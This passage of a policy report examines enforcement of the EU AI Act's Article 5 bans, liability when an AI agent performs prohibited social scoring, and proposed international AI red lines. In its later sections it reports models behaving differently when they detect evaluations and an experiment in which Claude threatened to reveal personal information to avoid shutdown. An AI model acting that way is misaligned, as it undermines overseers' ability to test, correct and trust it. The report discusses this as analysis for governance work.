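National market surveillance authorities handle most of the enforcement. They can demand documents, inspect products and order companies to withdraw them. A country may give this role to a telecoms regulator, a data protection authority or several bodies. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the Union's own institutions. The Commission cannot fine a national police force under Article 5, but it can take a government to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law.

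The first eight bans took effect six months before anyone could impose fines for breaking them. The Future of Privacy Forum dates their enforcement to 2 August 2025, when the Act's provisions on penalties and national authorities took effect. The Act's chapter on market surveillance, which includes the right to complain to an authority, followed on 2 August 2026. In the meantime people could ask a national court to stop a banned practice, as the Commission points out in the Guidelines, but they had to pay for the case themselves.

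Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and several missed the deadline. The Act requires them to provide adequate staff and to report on resources every two years, but it sets no minimum. It is therefore unclear how many inspectors across the 27 countries work on Article 5. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that a unit of the Commission's AI Office has 36 staff. That unit evaluates the most advanced AI models, so the figure does not measure how many people in member states look for illegal uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in workplaces.

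An authority also has to find out about a breach. Providers will have to register many high-risk systems in an EU database and report serious incidents. Most of the bans in Article 5 have no equivalent requirement, since hardly anyone would register an illegal product. The exception is live identification by police, who must notify the authorities each time they use it lawfully. For the other bans, authorities depend on complaints, whistleblowers, journalists and their own inspections.

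How well enforcement through complaints works depends on whether people can see the practice. Anyone can visit a nudifier website, and marchers can photograph a van with cameras on its roof. Employees may hear about emotion recognition from a works council or from the supplier's advertising. Welfare claimants usually cannot see their risk scores, as the French and Swedish cases showed, so the social scoring ban relies on complaints from people who mostly don't know they have been scored.

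### The known cases

No fine under Article 5 had become public by early December 2026, and the known complaints and inquiries are few.

Most calls for enforcement concern Hungary. Simon and colleagues asked the AI Office to obtain technical details from the Hungarian authorities. More than 40 organisations signed an open letter urging the Commission to investigate Hungary's plan to use facial recognition at Pride, and the Commission said in 2025 that it would examine the plan. After the Pécs march, three groups renewed the demand in EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* (2025). Their appeal, also covered in Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*, called for infringement proceedings, which can bring a government before the Court of Justice. A year after the law passed, ECNL still described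 the use of facial recognition in Hungary as unchallenged.

The Commission moved faster on intimate images, but against different companies. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how nudifier apps reach users through their platforms. An app store that lists a nudifier is not necessarily its provider, so these questions may never lead to a case under Article 5. They could still be effective, because an app that is removed from both big app stores loses an easy way to find customers.

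On social scoring, no authority had announced any action by mid-2026. The Dutch, French and Swedish cases all rely on other laws.

### Why there have been so few cases

One explanation is that the bans deter people. The Act's highest fines are a good reason to cancel a doubtful project before it starts. Cancelled projects leave no trace, so this explanation is hard to disprove. It is most plausible for large companies with legal departments and for the clearer bans, such as the one on emotion recognition at work. It is less convincing for public bodies, since some countries may fine them little or nothing, and for nudifier sites, whose business was already making pictures that could break criminal law.

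Another explanation is that the authorities are late, understaffed or cautious. The missed deadlines support this, as does the lack of any announced result on Hungary, where the legislation was public and campaigners had supplied the legal analysis. But some of the delay is normal. The French fine against Clearview came about 17 months after the coordinated complaints of May 2021, and the French authority had received other complaints before that. By December 2026, authorities had been able to impose fines under Article 5 for 16 months, and the Act's complaint procedure had applied for only four. An authority may also prefer a familiar law to a new one that no court has interpreted. In that case, authorities could be acting against the practices even if there were few Article 5 cases.

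There may also be no violations to find. That is probably true of the general citizen score that Europeans imagined in China, since nobody has shown that a European government runs one. But the explanation doesn't hold for scoring as a whole. Whether the ban covers the French family benefits algorithm, for instance, is a serious legal question. If an authority investigated and found no breach, other agencies would at least learn where the limit lies.

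The lack of social scoring cases is weak evidence of whether the ban works, because the practice is hard to see and the legal test is vague. Late and cautious enforcement explains more of the overall record than deterrence or a lack of violations does, though deterrence may well have stopped projects that will never become public. The ban on intimate images should give a clearer answer. If the biggest nudifier sites still undress pictures a year later and draw as many European visitors as Mantzarlis recorded before the ban, neither deterrence nor a lack of violations can explain an absence of fines.

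## Whether bans can govern advanced AI

Every ban in Article 5 of the AI Act concerns a particular use, such as scoring people or reading employees' emotions. This works well for a product with one purpose, such as an app that undresses people in photographs. A general-purpose AI model can competently do many different tasks, such as helping a student with an essay or a landlord with rejection letters, and its maker may have had neither use in mind. AI agents add to the problem because they carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, choosing which websites to search and which tools to use.

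The European Commission proposed the AI Act before AI agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the law assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is on the market, and that the people who make and use it have clear roles. Most agents still count as AI systems, so the bans apply to them, but it is harder to say who has broken a ban when an agent does something prohibited.

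### An assistant that screens tenants

A hypothetical landlord with twelve flats uses an AI office agent, which a small software firm built on a model it rents from a large AI company. The landlord types, "Find out which of these 40 applicants would be reliable tenants." The agent looks up their names, reads several years of their social media posts, notes who goes to parties or protests, and ranks them. The landlord rejects the bottom 30.

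This probably meets every condition of the social scoring ban. An AI system evaluated people on years of behaviour, the ranking led to refusals, and posts written for friends have little to do with paying rent. If the agent had compared only incomes and past rent payments, it would probably be outside the ban, like an ordinary credit score.

**The landlord** is the easiest to hold responsible. The exemption for personal use does not apply, because the European Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. Its Guidelines also count misuse as "use", even if the supplier could not have foreseen it. The ban does not require anyone to intend a social score, which weakens the landlord's best defence, that nobody told the agent to look at parties or protests. The landlord would also have to show an inspector that the ranking used only relevant data, which is impossible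 if the agent kept no record of what it read.

The software firm's liability depends on what it sold. If it advertised tenant screening and let the agent read social networks for that purpose, it broke the ban by supplying a system capable of causing the prohibited treatment, even if no one had yet been refused a flat. If it sold a general office assistant, an authority would ask whether such use was reasonably likely. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. It accepts that some providers can do little beyond giving instructions and restricting prohibited uses, especially where a ban depends on a very specific purpose. Its examples are the five bans from crime prediction to live face recognition. Social scoring is not among them, so the firm may have to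 make its agent refuse to judge people's character from their posts.

Excluding a use in the terms of service may not protect the firm. Gardhouse and colleagues report that under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a bare disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other documents show that the excluded uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft does not cover the bans, but it would be odd if a disclaimer gave a firm more protection under them, since they are the stricter part of the law.

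**The model's maker** is the hardest to reach, because Article 5 applies to AI systems and a model without an interface is not yet a system. The Act gives the makers of the most advanced models separate duties, which a voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail. Signatories must always assess four risks, which do not include tenant screening: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

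If the landlord had used the AI company's own assistant, that company would be the system's provider and would be in the software firm's position. The regulator would also change, because since the 2026 amendments the Commission's AI Office has supervised systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, while national authorities generally supervise the rest.

The agent may also have used a people-search service run by another company. Gardhouse and colleagues note that companies that make tools for agents often fall outside the Act's main categories. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* reads the bans more broadly. Since Article 5 does not mention "providers" or "deployers", it may bind anyone who supplies or uses a prohibited system. But the search company would still have to supply or use such a system, and an ordinary database of public posts is not one.

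Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". The applicants know only that they did not get the flat. The landlord knows who was rejected, the software firm knows which websites the agent could open, and the AI company knows most about the model.

A narrower rule could suit agents better. Lawmakers could forbid anyone to use social media posts when choosing tenants, as EU law already forbids lenders to take information from social networks when assessing applicants. The software firm could block social media sites for that task, and an inspector could check the agent's records for visits to them. Such a rule would miss a landlord who found the same information elsewhere, but nobody would have to decide whether a party was "unrelated" to renting a flat.

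### Uses, behaviour and capabilities

Scientists and campaigners who worry about the most advanced systems also want other kinds of limits. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviours, which a system must not engage in no matter who instructs it. Some proposals would go further and forbid a system from having a dangerous capability, even one it never uses.

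The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI scientists from China and the West. Their best-known statement on red lines, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out of a meeting in Beijing that March. It contains five:

- no AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help;
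- none should act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- none should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Three of these lines forbid a system from being "able to" do something, so a model that could copy itself would cross the first line even if it never tried. It would cross the second only if it sought power.

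The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. It does not prescribe a list, but its examples include bans on AI in nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, AI that impersonates humans without disclosure, and social scoring. The social scoring ban began with a mistaken picture of China and is now suggested as a global rule, although the term still has no agreed definition.

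In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported developing it.

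| Proposed red line | What it limits | What would count as a breach | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear command (Global Call) | Use | Software decides on a launch or can order one | The nuclear state itself; others only if it admits inspectors |
| No lethal autonomous weapons (Global Call) | Use | A weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision | The army that owns it; outsiders rarely |
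| No mass surveillance or social scoring (Global Call) | Use | Depends on the definition | Courts, data protection authorities, journalists |
| No hidden impersonation of humans (Global Call) | Use | A person talks to an AI without being told | Regulators and journalists, by trying the service |
| No undue power seeking (IDAIS) | Behaviour | An agent acquires money or access that its task does not require | The developer and the deployer, from the agent's records |
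| No copying or improving itself without approval (IDAIS) | Capability | A model manages it in a controlled test | The developer, and outside testers with access |
| No serious help with weapons of mass destruction (IDAIS) | Capability | People or tests do much better with the model than without it | Government laboratories and cleared testers |
| No damaging cyberattacks on its own (IDAIS) | Capability | A model completes such an attack on a simulated network | The developer, outside testers, security agencies |
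| No consistent deception about these limits (IDAIS) | Capability | A model reliably hides what it can or would do | Outside testers, but least reliably |
| No superintelligence (2025 statement) | Capability | Hard to define before anyone has built it | Governments, indirectly, by monitoring chips and large training runs |

Bans on uses have the same difficulties as Article 5. Bans on behaviour need a test of what is normal for the task, as the word "unduly" shows. An agent that buys extra computing power to finish a job on time may be seeking power or doing its work.

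Bans on capabilities have a clear advantage, because testers can look for a breach before anyone gets hurt, but their wording is still open to argument. Gardhouse and colleagues mention a group, most likely sponsored by the Chinese state, that reportedly used agents based on Anthropic's Claude for cyber-espionage. This may or may not cross the fourth IDAIS line. People chose to run the operation, so a lawyer could dispute that the agents acted "autonomously", and it is unclear how much stolen information is equivalent to a serious financial loss. The line on self-improvement is similarly open to interpretation. If an engineer approves hundreds of changes a day that an AI system has written for its own successor, the approval may be only a formality.

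Campaigners do not all mean the same thing by a red line. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas from a workshop, ranging from children's safety to autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and notes that participants did not fully agree on the details. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a Geneva event on human rights still wanted a shared understanding of what a red line is, and favoured a definition based on human rights law. Such a definition would easily cover social scoring, but it gives little help in deciding how much knowledge of viruses a model may have.

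### Proving that a model is safe

IDAIS would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and would open their markets only to countries whose rules an international audit found to meet a common standard. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice, adds that developers should make their case to the authorities in their own country.

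Someone in government would still have to judge the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 125 staff at the EU's AI Office in late 2025, in six units, two of which deal with the rules for agents. METR, a private organisation that tests what advanced AI agents can do, had about 30 people working on that alone. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earned $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and far more in industry.

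Tests can also mislead. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that language models often recognise evaluations, and that agents can behave well when they expect to be watched and differently otherwise. If a model copies itself in a test, that is good evidence that it can, but a model that doesn't may be unable to or may have recognised the test. The fifth IDAIS line forbids this kind of deception, but testers would need some other way to detect it.

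Europe already has a weaker version of capability limits. Under the Code of Practice, a company that makes one of the most advanced models must define levels of risk linked to what the model can do, add a safety margin, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. But the company chooses many of the tests and safeguards and justifies its choices to the AI Office. So the EU controls capabilities with a standard and applies flat bans only to uses. By the time Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

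### What governments have agreed

The Global Call's deadline is the end of December 2026, and by early December governments had not agreed on any such red lines. A supporter interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* had described a slower route, in which governments would discuss the idea at a summit in India and a UN meeting in Geneva, then begin negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. This plan would not have produced enforceable limits by the deadline.

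The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is more modest. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company could keep every promise and still release a model that crosses all five IDAIS lines.

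Governments have gone further on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to have experts draft international rules within two years. It did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

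The American and Chinese governments both talk about human control. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

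MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar remarks by Chinese leaders. At a forum on AI that year, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", supported by laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, chose these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. They are good evidence of what Chinese leaders will say in public, but weaker evidence of what they would let foreign inspectors see.

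"Human control" and "involved" can also mean very little. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each. A government could call this human involvement, while critics would say the software had made the decisions. Unless the Geneva rules specify how much time and information the officer must have, the government could claim to comply.

### A company's red lines under pressure

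Private companies also set red lines. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified US military work but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and in early 2026 it pressured Anthropic over both restrictions.

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two exclusions. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, but considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current AI was not reliable enough to run them. That limit could therefore change as the technology improved.

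The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. In his view, a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces make operational decisions. This is a reasonable concern in a democracy, where voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. Anthropic replied that it was only deciding what to sell.

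On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a label that restricts its role in military contracts. Anthropic said no American company had publicly received that label before, and sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked these measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned the government's retaliation and did not decide whether the military must accept a supplier's limits.

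OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break. It said it shared Anthropic's two red lines, but the contract terms it published worded them differently. They allowed all lawful uses and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack, and the Department can rewrite it. Critics therefore doubted that the contract added much to the rules the military already had. OpenAI answered that its safeguards also included running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety systems and involving its own staff.

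The two sides also meant different things by "mass surveillance". Amodei pointed out that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. An official who takes "mass surveillance" to mean illegal wiretaps can truthfully say that the law already forbids it, even though buying and combining these records remains lawful. A few days after the deal, OpenAI published an additional clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies.

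Anthropic kept its red lines, but they did little to limit what the military could do, because a competitor was ready to supply it on other terms. A company also has few ways to check how a customer uses its model on a classified network. Private red lines can give engineers and the public early warning of a dispute, but to stop the practice itself, a law would have to bind both the government and every supplier.

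### The case for bans on advanced AI

Governments can agree on a few simple bans even if they disagree about most other things. American and Chinese officials have very different ideas of acceptable surveillance, but neither side wants software to start a nuclear war. They would find it much harder to agree on how to weigh the benefits and risks of each new model. Banning a dangerous product everywhere also helps cautious companies, which could otherwise lose customers to bolder ones, as Anthropic did.

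Flat bans also suit harm that nobody can undo. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that without enforceable limits the damage could become widespread and irreversible. For example, if a model helps someone make a new virus, the first mistake could kill millions of people.

### The case against them

The main practical objection is that technology changes faster than the law. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI only late in the negotiations on the Act, and companies were already selling agents by the time the bans applied. Rules for capabilities may become outdated even faster. The Act identifies the most advanced models partly by how much computation was used to train them, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less. If the threshold stays fixed, it will miss dangerous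 models, but lowering it would cover many harmless ones.

Bans on AI are harder to verify than bans on landmines or blinding lasers, which inspectors can find and count. A developer can copy a model's parameters in minutes and keep them in any data centre. An army can change a weapon's software so that it no longer requires human approval. The largest training runs are easier to detect because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. A limit on training is therefore more practical to enforce than a limit on how people later use a model. But it would also stop useful research, and it would depend on states letting others inspect their data centres.

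Finally, a ban may rest on an imagined danger. European lawmakers were wrong about the Chinese citizen score, and a sceptic could reasonably ask whether governments are about to repeat the mistake with advanced AI. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and no AI system is known to have escaped its developers and spread across the internet.

### False claims and forecasts

"China gives every citizen a score" was a claim about the present, which people could have tested in 2021 by reading Chinese rules or asking residents of Chinese cities. "AI systems may escape human control" is a forecast, so the lack of a case today does not make it false, just as a year without a flood does not show that a town needs no flood defences.

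But this is not a reason to accept every forecast. A useful one specifies what will happen and by when, so that people can later tell whether it was right. The 2024 IDAIS statement warns of catastrophe "within our lifetimes", which lawmakers can do little to check. The group's London declaration is more specific. It predicted that within a year non-state actors with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have had, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Security agencies should be able to judge by the middle of 2027 whether that was true.

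Forecasts also rely on claims about the present, which need checking too. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked in a simulated company and read in its emails that the managers planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal personal information unless they changed their minds. The experiment is evidence that a model can behave this way under conditions that researchers designed, but not that AI assistants are blackmailing their employers. A politician who claimed that they are would be repeating the error about China.

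Lawmakers who act on a forecast can allow for error by naming the evidence that would justify relaxing the ban, as the superintelligence statement does in general terms, and by setting a date to review the ban. The European Commission already has to consider every year whether Article 5 needs changing. Such a review would be most useful if it compared each forecast with what happened, including forecasts that were too mild.
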